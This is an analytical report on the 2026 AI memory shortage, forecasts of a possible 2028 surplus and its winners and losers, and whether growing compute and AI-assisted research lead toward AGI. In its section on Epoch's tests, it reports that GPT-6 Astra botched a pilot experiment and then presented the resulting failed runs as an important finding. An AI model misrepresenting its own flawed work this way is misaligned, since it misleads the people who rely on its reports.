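A memory maker that predicts years of shortage gives customers a reason to sign long agreements now, and it supports its own share price. GF Securities is a broker, so it earns money when clients trade, and clients trade more when they expect large changes. TrendForce, Counterpoint and Sigmaintell sell research and advice to the electronics industry, which includes both buyers and sellers of memory, so they have less reason to favor one side. Striking forecasts still bring them attention, as they do for DIGITIMES, which sells subscriptions.

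The makers know what their customers are asking for, and Mehrotra says customers want more memory over the next five years than Micron can promise. But customers tend to over-order during a shortage, so their requests are a poor guide to what they will buy in 2028. Outside forecasters seem more reliable on that question, though their record is not good either. As late as July 2026, TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027.

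### How much of the extra spending pays for higher prices?

The TrendForce estimate described earlier implies that for every $100 in cloud companies' 2026 budgets, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise by $55, from $47 to $102. That is more than the $50 increase in the whole budget, so spending on everything else would fall by 9%, from $53 to $48.

TrendForce also expects makers to supply 27% more server DRAM and HBM in 2027. If cloud companies' memory purchases grow by the same percentage, then for every $100 of their total spending in 2026, the additional memory would cost about $13 at 2026 prices, and higher memory prices would add about $42. Everything they buy in 2027 would cost about $108 at 2026 memory prices, so a 50% rise in spending would buy only about 8% more equipment, assuming the prices of other parts do not change.

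This implies that memory will cost about 70% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, even though TrendForce expects only small quarterly rises. Most of that increase has already happened, because prices climbed so quickly during 2026 that they will end the year far above its average. HBM prices will also rise further in 2027.

The result depends heavily on memory's share of the budget. Spending on other equipment would shrink only if memory took more than about 65% of the $150. Morgan Stanley expects memory to take more than half of cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, according to a summary linked from 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). If the share were half, spending on everything else would grow by 42%. TrendForce's figure may also be too high now that it has lowered its forecast of DRAM sales in 2027. Under both estimates, capacity would still grow much more slowly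 than spending.

Cheaper memory would have the opposite effect. If memory prices halved in 2028, equipment that cost $150 in 2027 would cost $99. A cloud company with the same budget could buy about 50% more equipment, if it could also get the chips and the power. Some of the savings would therefore go into buying more memory, which would slow the fall in its price.

### New factories

Makers can increase output without new factories by fitting more memory onto each wafer. TrendForce expects this to provide part of the growth in 2027, with new factories contributing in the second half of the year. Micron's executives say meaningful new supply may not arrive until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*).

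| Maker | New capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X in Cheongju, for HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | First factory at Yongin | Opens in 2027, with more supply from 2028 |
| Micron | First new factory in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Second new factory in Idaho | End of 2028 |
| Micron | First factory in New York State | Supply from 2030 |
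| Samsung | P5 at Pyeongtaek | 2028 |
| CXMT | Expansion in China | Larger supply from 2028 |

Micron gave the dates for its three factories in December 2025 and may have changed them since. A factory also reaches full output well after it opens, because installing machines and reducing the number of faulty chips takes time.

Several of these projects will add supply in 2028, just when Kang expects cloud companies to stop increasing their spending. That is the usual pattern before memory prices fall. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could make the fall steeper. Its state-backed shareholders want China to depend less on foreign chips, so it may keep expanding at prices that would make other manufacturers stop. EconoTimes reports that most of the new capacity planned in China should be ready within two years.

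### Would long-term agreements hold?

Memory makers hope contracts will protect them this time. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026, Micron had signed 16 agreements that run from 2026 to 2030. Each is "take-or-pay", so the customer has to pay for the memory even if it doesn't want it, and each sets a minimum and a maximum price. The customers were four large hyperscalers, some medium-sized technology companies and nine smaller suppliers to carmakers.

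Micron had 26 agreements by November and had sold 75% of its 2027 output. Some of the agreements have no price terms, so they guarantee how much Micron will sell but not at what price. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output to 14 customers. Samsung has signed with 10, is negotiating with another 10 and wants agreements to cover 60–70% of its capacity. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that such contracts could make the cycle milder.

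As of June, Micron's customers had put up $22 billion in cash deposits and letters of credit to guarantee at least $100 billion of purchases that Micron could enforce, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about $22 for every $100 of memory a customer had promised to buy. If the same memory later cost $50 elsewhere, the customer could give up the $22, spend $50 and be $28 better off than by keeping its promise. Micron could sue for the rest, which a hyperscaler would have to pay, but a neocloud or startup that had run out of money could not.

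The solar industry has already tested contracts like these. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay almost $800 million to Hemlock, a silicon maker, over take-or-pay contracts the subsidiary had signed before silicon prices collapsed. Although the contracts were enforceable, the subsidiary could not afford to pay, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

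Memory agreements passed a much easier test in late 2026. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that some Chinese cloud companies reduced their orders of server DRAM for 2027 but kept the amounts they had promised to buy. North American cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM they gave up. The agreements would be under more strain if the North American companies also cut back.

Even if every customer with an agreement honored it, prices for other buyers could fall sharply. If agreements cover 60% of output and total demand drops by 10%, the whole drop falls on the other 40%, where demand shrinks by a quarter. Hyperscalers with more memory than they need could also sell some of it or buy less later. The agreements would protect memory makers' income more than they would keep prices high for PC buyers.

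During the shortage, the same arrangement works against smaller buyers. Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, which assembles memory chips into modules for PCs, described the tightening supply in Han's *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026). According to the article, the imbalance is likely to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more agreements.

### A glut while AI keeps growing

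Memory makers sell mainly to companies installing new servers. If cloud companies bought as many servers in 2028 as in 2027, the number in use would keep growing quickly, but their demand for new memory would not grow. The AI industry could have another record year while memory makers struggled to sell the output of their new factories.

HBM and server modules take about half of the world's DRAM. Suppose cloud companies buy the same amount in 2028 as in 2027 while total output grows by 25%. All other buyers would then have to take 50% more. If their demand at existing prices did not grow, prices would fall by 33% with a price elasticity of 1, or 56% with an elasticity of 0.5, according to the formula used earlier for chip rents. The first fall is slightly larger than Counterpoint's range of 20–30%, and the second is slightly larger than GF Securities' base case of 50%.

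A small drop in demand for HBM could lead to a much larger increase in the supply of ordinary memory. If AI chip makers needed 10 fewer units of HBM, the wafers this freed could produce about 30 units of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce thinks high prices may lead cloud companies to put less memory in each server and AI chip designers to use less HBM. Companies that have learned to manage with less memory might not go back to buying more after prices fall.

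A shortage of AI chips can also reduce demand for memory. Chinese cloud companies cut their memory orders for 2027 partly because they could not get enough GPUs. They presumably still wanted the compute, but they could not use the memory without the GPUs.

Flash storage may be in oversupply as early as 2027. TrendForce expects makers to produce 25–30% more of it that year, and Chinese companies have cut orders by more than North American ones have added. It expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, and prices for all types of flash to be falling from the second. But it also expects flash revenue to grow by 29% over the year, to $419 billion. If so, the average price would be about the same as in 2026, and the oversupply would hurt makers less than usual.

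DRAM makers could absorb an even larger fall in prices. In June 2026 Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for its next quarter, so making the chips would cost 14% of revenue. Research and other operating expenses of $1.65 billion would add about 4%, based on the $41.5 billion of revenue that Micron (2026) reported for the quarter before. Prices would have to fall by about four-fifths from mid-2026 levels before Micron stopped making a profit. A surplus would begin after a somewhat smaller fall, because investors also need a return on the factories. New factories could make the necessary fall smaller still by adding costs, especially if they ran half empty.

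None of the base forecasts for 2028 comes near such a fall. GF Securities' weak-demand case comes closer, with prices falling 75% to $4 per gigabyte, but that is still about the price at the peak of the previous cycle in 2021. Memory will therefore probably be much cheaper in 2028, but a true surplus would probably require cloud companies to cut their purchases sharply just as the new factories open.

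## Who would gain and lose from a surplus?

In a surplus, people who buy phones and PCs would gain from cheaper memory, and people who rent AI chips would gain from cheaper compute. The same low prices would hurt the companies that own the chips and factories, along with their shareholders, lenders and workers. Many households would both gain and lose, because they buy laptops and also have retirement savings in technology shares.

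### What buyers pay now

In mid-2025, 32 gigabytes of DDR5 memory for a desktop PC cost about $100 in the US. GF Securities expects memory to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. At that price, 32 gigabytes would cost $512 before the retailer's margin. Graphics cards use another type of DRAM. If its price rises as much per gigabyte, the 16 gigabytes on a card like Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti will cost about $200 more than in mid-2025. The card's list price at launch was $749.

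On December 2, the market researcher IDC published new forecasts for phones and PCs, which Gangwar (2026) covers in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The 2025 and 2026 phone prices and the 2025 PC shipments below are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| IDC's figures | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
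| Phones under $200 | 533 million | no figure | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC also expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, mainly because AI customers have already claimed about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, average DRAM prices rose 47% and flash prices 63%, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

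The rise in the average phone price exaggerates how much the price of a given model goes up. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no other phone changes in price. Suppose phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025, so that all the others averaged about $690. The decline in cheap phones' share of sales would then account for about $130 of the $227 rise in the average between 2025 and 2027. The true figure is smaller, because some phones left the category when their makers raised the price above $200.

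Some of the damage also doesn't show up in prices. In iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, IDC gives the example of a phone that used to have 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, and might now have 8 GB and 128 GB for the same price.

IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028 and advises people who need a phone or laptop to buy now. Some shops still sell laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500. GF Securities' forecast implies a wholesale price of roughly $15 per gigabyte in late 2026, or $240 for the memory in such a laptop. The laptop makers probably bought their memory earlier or under a cheaper agreement, so these offers may not last.

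### How much cheaper could a laptop become?

An AI surplus would reach ordinary buyers most directly through memory factories. Makers produce HBM in the same factories as ordinary DRAM, using much the same process, so they can switch to ordinary DRAM by starting new wafers with a different chip design. Wafers already partly finished as HBM can't be converted. A DRAM wafer takes around three months to pass through a factory, and the chips then need testing and mounting. The first extra modules might reach PC makers four to six months after the decision to switch, compared with two or three years for a new factory.

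In late 2025 IDC worried about a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity" to AI, according to *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*. Memory makers moved the wafers because HBM paid better, so they would have the same reason to move them back if AI companies stopped buying, although their machines for stacking HBM would stand idle.

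A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a phone with 8 illustrate the possible savings, assuming both makers pay the same price per gigabyte.

| Price per gigabyte | Memory in the laptop | Memory in the phone | Saving on the laptop | Saving on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 (GF Securities' peak for 2027) | $256 | $128 | none | none |
| $8 (its base case for 2028) | $128 | $64 | $128 | $64 |
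| $4 (its weak-demand case) | $64 | $32 | $192 | $96 |
| $3 (roughly the price in mid-2025) | $48 | $24 | $208 | $104 |

A full return to the old price would take about a quarter off an $800 laptop and 15% off a phone at IDC's average price for 2027. The laptop figure seems reasonable. HP put memory and storage at about 35% of the cost of a PC's parts in early 2026, according to Particle News' *IDC warns of record 2026 smartphone slump as AI memory crunch bites*. If the parts of an $800 laptop cost $600, memory and storage would account for $210.

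Buyers would wait for some of this saving, because PC makers would first sell the machines they had built with expensive memory. In 2000, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the prices of 242 products with their makers' costs and found that in more than two-thirds of the markets, prices rose faster after a cost increase than they fell after a decrease. PC makers could also keep prices the same and restore the memory they had removed, which would suit people who need a faster machine better than people who need a cheap one.

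IDC's analysts do not expect a return to the old prices. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". The 4 gigabytes of memory in such a phone cost about $12 in mid-2025. In GF Securities' forecasts for 2028, they would cost $32 in the base case, which is too much for a $100 phone, and $16 in the weak-demand case. A true surplus could therefore bring the $100 phone back, though an ordinary fall in prices probably wouldn't.

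IDC's analysts also do not expect PC sales to rebound if AI demand cools, according to Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*. They forecast growth of only 4% in PC shipments in 2028, partly because they expect memory makers to serve AI and server customers first, a constraint that a surplus would remove.

Memory makers could resist by cutting output, as they did in 2023. Each company may legally do this on its own, but agreeing on prices is a crime in the United States, where Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida paid more than $700 million in fines for fixing prices between 1999 and 2002. Cuts would probably come late, because memory would still be very profitable at half the price. In the last slump, cuts did not prevent a fall of 68%, and China's CXMT now has its own reasons to keep producing. Makers can probably stop prices from staying below cost for years, but they are unlikely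 to keep them near their 2026 level.

### Could used AI chips go into home PCs?

Some people hope to get the data center hardware itself. The blog post *Free Graphic Cards for Everyone* describes a crash after which millions of used H100s flood the market and people run powerful AI models at their own desks.

Most of that hardware won't work in a home PC. The common version of the H100 is a module that bolts onto a large board with seven others. It draws up to 700 watts and has no fan, no display connector and no plug that fits a PC. GB300s sit in liquid-cooled racks that draw about 130 kilowatts, as much as about 70 ordinary American household circuits can supply. PC owners can't reuse the HBM either, because it shares a package with the processor and removing it is impractical.

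The ordinary memory in servers mostly comes on modules that home PCs don't accept. A workshop can unsolder the chips and mount them on PC modules, but this is profitable only while memory is expensive, which it wouldn't be in a surplus. Flash drives are easier to reuse, since many need only an adapter.

Nvidia also makes an H100 that fits a standard PC slot, but it runs games poorly. When the Chinese reviewer Geekerwan tested one in 2023, it scored slightly lower on a graphics benchmark than the graphics built into some laptop processors. Hobbyists who want to run AI models could make better use of surplus hardware. They already buy Nvidia's V100 modules from 2017 for a small fraction of the original price and attach them to PCs with adapter boards.

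When the hardware does fit, buyers can get it cheaply after a bust, as they did with used mining cards. People mined the cryptocurrency ether mostly on gaming cards, and sold them when mining stopped being profitable. Ether fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December. The 8-gigabyte version of AMD's RX 580, which launched at $229, sold for more than $400 during the boom and for around $120 used in early 2019.

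Ether fell again in 2022, and in September the Ethereum network stopped using miners. Nvidia's RTX 3080 had launched at $699, and resellers got more than $1,500 for it in 2021. By the autumn of 2022, a used one cost about $500. Buyers who waited paid around two-thirds less than the peak price and more than a quarter less than the launch price.

Buyers of new cards did less well. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 51% in the year to October 2022, and the company deliberately shipped fewer cards until shops had sold their stock. In November it launched the RTX 4080, the successor to the 3080, at $1,199. Nvidia had also sold some mining-only cards without display connectors, which were of little use to gamers when the boom ended. Most AI chips are much more like those cards than like the RTX 3080.

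People who want a graphics card would gain more from new cards than from used ones. If Nvidia sold fewer AI chips, it would have more factory capacity and memory available for gaming cards, and more reason to make them.

### Cheaper compute and AI services

Rented compute needs no adapter, and anyone with a credit card can benefit from a lower rent the same day. An H200 rented for $6.88 an hour in late November, so a student who needed eight of them for 100 hours would have paid about $5,500. In the earlier example of a surplus, competition from newer chips pushed the rent down to about 63 cents an hour, and the same job would cost about $500.

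The saving on AI services would be smaller. Anthropic spent about 48% of its second-quarter revenue on compute. If its compute cost half as much and it passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by about 24%. The saving would also come late, because Anthropic buys much of its compute under long contracts. A rival that rented chips at the lower price could undercut Anthropic.

Open-weight models would get cheaper sooner, because the companies hosting them offer the same models and compete mainly on price. A company that built its product on such a model could switch to a cheaper host within days. Subscribers to services like ChatGPT might pay the same monthly price but get higher usage limits.

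Some services could become more expensive during a surplus if investors stopped covering AI companies' losses. OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs would have to fall by 57% for that revenue to cover them. Without investors' money, OpenAI might have to raise prices or limit free use even as chip rents fell.

### Who could build on cheap compute?

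David Cahn thinks low prices would mainly hurt investors and help founders. In his 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital, he argued that falling prices for GPU computing are good for innovation and startups, which would also benefit from what engineers had learned during the boom. Later users of fiber, such as video services, also benefited from low prices.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, doubts the comparison. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, he argues that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would not let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware. This is probably right for startups that want to train the most capable models, since they would need tens of thousands of well-connected chips. But a startup that sells software for hospitals only needs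 to run a good model cheaply, which it can do on old chips.

Universities would gain because they usually can't afford enough compute to pursue all their ideas. Older chips may even be better than newer ones for simulating weather or molecules, which often requires very precise arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 does this arithmetic at only about a twenty-fifth of the speed of the older H200, because Nvidia made room for the less precise arithmetic that AI models use.

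Surviving cloud companies could buy data centers from failed ones. Suppose a buyer gets the $4.5 million rack and site from the earlier example for $1 million when the rack has four years left. The buyer would need about 80 cents per chip-hour, instead of $1.90, to earn the same 10% return, so it could make money at a rent that had bankrupted the first owner. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be strong bidders, so a crash might leave the cloud market with fewer competitors.

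### Investors, lenders and workers

Shareholders would lose first. In the third week of November 2026, the Nasdaq dropped 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). High interest rates and a leadership crisis at Nvidia contributed, and share futures rebounded the following Monday. But the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that AI companies' valuations still depend on very ambitious earnings expectations.

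A longer fall in share prices would affect people who never chose to buy AI shares. About 62% of Americans own stocks, many of them through retirement accounts. In late 2025, the 20 largest companies made up 52% of the S&P 500's value. If those 20 lost half their value and the rest lost nothing, someone with $50,000 in an index fund would lose $13,000. Most households would lose much less than the average, because the richest tenth of Americans own close to 90% of the shares.

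Lenders are repaid before shareholders, but how much they recover would still depend on the resale price of used chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the risks to investors. If the first owner of the rack above still owed $2.5 million when the site sold for $1 million, the lender would lose 60% of what it was owed and the shareholders would lose everything. Neoclouds are the borrowers most likely to fail. Private credit funds lend some pension savings to AI projects, so savers could lose on loans as well as on shares.

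Chip and memory makers would lose sales if their customers stopped expanding. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, so a 30% fall would cost it almost $140 billion a year. Memory makers' profit margins protect them better than they did in 2022, but investors have priced their shares on the expectation that those margins will continue.

*Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) reports that half a million people lost their jobs in the telecommunications crash. In an AI crash, construction workers would be among the most exposed, because a data center needs far more people to build it than to run it. They would also have few other construction jobs to move to. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that US nonresidential construction spending outside data centers and power has fallen 13% over the past year, after adjusting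 for costs, and that spending on factories has fallen 22%.

### Electricity customers

Utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion in power lines, plants and other infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, much of it to supply data centers. They normally recover such costs from all their customers over decades. Suppose a utility with 500,000 customers spends $500 million on lines and substations for one campus, and recovers 10% of that each year to cover depreciation and a return on its investment. If the campus never opens and no one else needs the equipment, each customer could pay an extra $100 a year.

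The danger comes mostly from canceled or half-finished projects. Most working data centers would stay on even in a surplus, so their owners would keep paying for electricity. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary if many data centers shut down. He expects long-distance power lines to be useful in most circumstances, and new power plants to serve other customers if there is demand.

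Regulators can put most of this risk on the data centers. MacCarthy recommends a separate class of electricity rates, a nonrefundable connection fee, and minimum payments even if the site uses less power than planned. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large customers. He also suggests that public agencies prepare to buy and repurpose stranded power equipment. Electricity customers in states with strong rules might even gain from a surplus, since spare power plants tend to make electricity cheaper.

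### Would cheaper goods make up for a recession?

MacCarthy expects the overbuilding to end in a recession, as the railroad and telecommunications booms did. In his 2025 essay, he cited Paul Kedrosky's estimate that AI capital spending was about 1.2% of US GDP, and asked what would support growth when that spending ended.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, finds that much less of the economy depends on the buildout. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would look without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that was imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. He estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it.

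If both ended, the model shows growth about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, "but nothing resembling a recession". Furman stresses that this is only one model. In October 2025, Oxford Economics' model showed the United States "flirting with recession" if technology investment slowed (Pringle, 2025, *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows*).

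The economic damage would depend mostly on how far share prices fell. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that people eventually spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. By that rule, households would spend $600 billion less a year, or almost 2% of GDP, which is enough to cause a recession if the Federal Reserve could not offset it. A wave of defaults could do further damage that Furman's simulation would probably not capture. MacCarthy's forecast is therefore plausible if a surplus comes with a severe stock market or credit crash, but probably not if it only leaves data centers half-empty.

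Some parts of the economy would recover as AI spending fell. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that rising prices for memory, other data center inputs and software have raised overall inflation. Furman adds that the extra demand from AI spending has pushed up interest rates, which holds back housing. Home builders and people who need a mortgage could gain from an end to the boom, if they kept their jobs and banks kept lending.

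Cheaper devices would not make up for even the mild slowdown in Furman's model. If Americans buy a tenth of the world's phones and a quarter of its PCs in a year like 2027, their share of the savings in the table above would be about $13 billion in GF Securities' base case and $22 billion at mid-2025 prices. A loss of half a percent of GDP would be about $160 billion. Cheaper compute would add to the gains, but much of that benefit would come years later, from products that don't exist yet.

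Memory could become much cheaper in 2028 even if AI companies don't fail, and PC buyers would be more likely to still have jobs than after a crash.

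## Does building more compute lead to AGI?

Many of the people paying for data centers expect more compute to lead to AGI. Their argument has four steps. Money buys compute. More compute and better algorithms make AI models more capable. The models become able to do most intellectual work. Finally, AI does more and more of the research on AI, so each new model arrives sooner. The argument for rapid progress depends on this last step, though people could invent AGI without AI's help.

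### How much compute does the money buy?

Money buys less compute than usual while memory is so expensive. Based on TrendForce's figures, cloud companies could spend 50% more in 2027 and get only about 8% more equipment. Morgan Stanley is more optimistic and forecasts that capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to about 120 in 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. If both are right, total compute will grow about 11-fold in three years.

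The compute used to train the largest models has grown faster than that. In 2024 Epoch estimated that it had been growing by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, the largest training run of 2028 would use about 90 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, so its share of the world's total would have to rise eightfold. Labs can do this for a while by connecting more chips and training for longer, but eventually training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips.

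Growth also depends on revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Since then, OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing and Anthropic's growth has slowed, so the loop may be weaker than it looked.

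### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error measures how far its predictions are from the actual text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that this error falls in a regular way as compute increases. A common way to write such a scaling law is

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error of a model trained with compute C, and L₀ is the part that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest, called the reducible error, falls as compute grows. Kaplan and his colleagues found an α of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

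| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible error |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 29% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

Returns therefore diminish even if the law holds. If one training run costs $100 million, the next 11% cut requires a $1 billion run, and the one after that requires a $10 billion run, unless compute gets cheaper. The law could also fail at a scale nobody has tried, because it summarizes past experiments.

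Labs could run out of text to train on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best use of more compute is to enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for about ten times the text. Epoch has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A lab that trains on 30 trillion tokens could increase its compute 100-fold before it ran out, which would take about three years if compute grew 4.5-fold a year. It would then need private data, text written by AI, or other ways to train.

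### Why small cuts in error can matter

Spending ten times the money cuts the error by only 11%, but that error is an average over all the words in a text, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose 100 words contain 100 units of reducible error, and 20 of those units come from three words that a reader could get right only by working something out. If a better model halves the error on those three words and does no better on the rest, the average falls by only 10%, but a user who needs those three words would notice a much larger improvement.

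Small improvements also add up over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 200 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The example assumes that one mistake ruins the task, so a model that corrects its mistakes would do better.

The length of the tasks AI can complete has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length AI can complete doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. At the newer rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

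Training on more text explains only part of the improvement in AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that labs apply after a model's initial training. One technique lets the model use more compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This also creates demand for data centers, because the model needs compute for every answer and not only for training.

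### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a lab get the same result with fewer chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the compute a lab uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a lab doubles its compute and also finds a method that needs a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

In 2024 Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Training compute grows 4.5 times a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows about 13 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of this growth comes from more compute and 40% from better algorithms. The halving time is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months, and the estimate covers only initial training.

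If companies stopped adding compute but algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would still grow 2.8-fold a year, so AI progress would continue, but more slowly.

### How general are the abilities?

AI has already solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem, showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory, one of the basic theories of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open question about prime numbers.

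AI models have an unusual advantage in mathematics because a computer can check a proof line by line. A lab can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward the attempts that pass. Nobody can check a research plan or a magazine graphic this way. Even among technical subjects, progress is uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

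Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work.

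In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person would have to understand the experiment to notice the mistake, which limits how much time the AI saves. AI has already met the standard in simpler work, such as making basic charts. Epoch dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates its chart-making.

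Newer models still fell short in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general capability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

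If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 percentage points in a month. Models would soon meet the standard at that pace, but the remaining requirements may be the hardest. All the tasks also come from one small research organization.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, which fits Epoch's results. AI in late 2026 can handle most of the range of tasks that AGI requires, but it is not reliable enough to do most skilled jobs without someone checking the work.

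### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

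The index had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Other ways of analyzing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4 times. The index also relies on tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it could remove confidential information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check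 the 80% figure.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning starts from effective compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and overall progress doubles, algorithms have to account for all of the extra growth, so they must improve two to three times as fast. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally:

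pace of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experimental compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range of two to three times therefore implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labor by four to nine. She raises this to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff similarly estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

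The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. With Epoch's growth rates, an overall speed-up of 1.1 times requires about 1.5 times as much labor, while a speed-up of 2.9 times requires about 32 times as much. The staff's own estimates are weak evidence. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge their effect.

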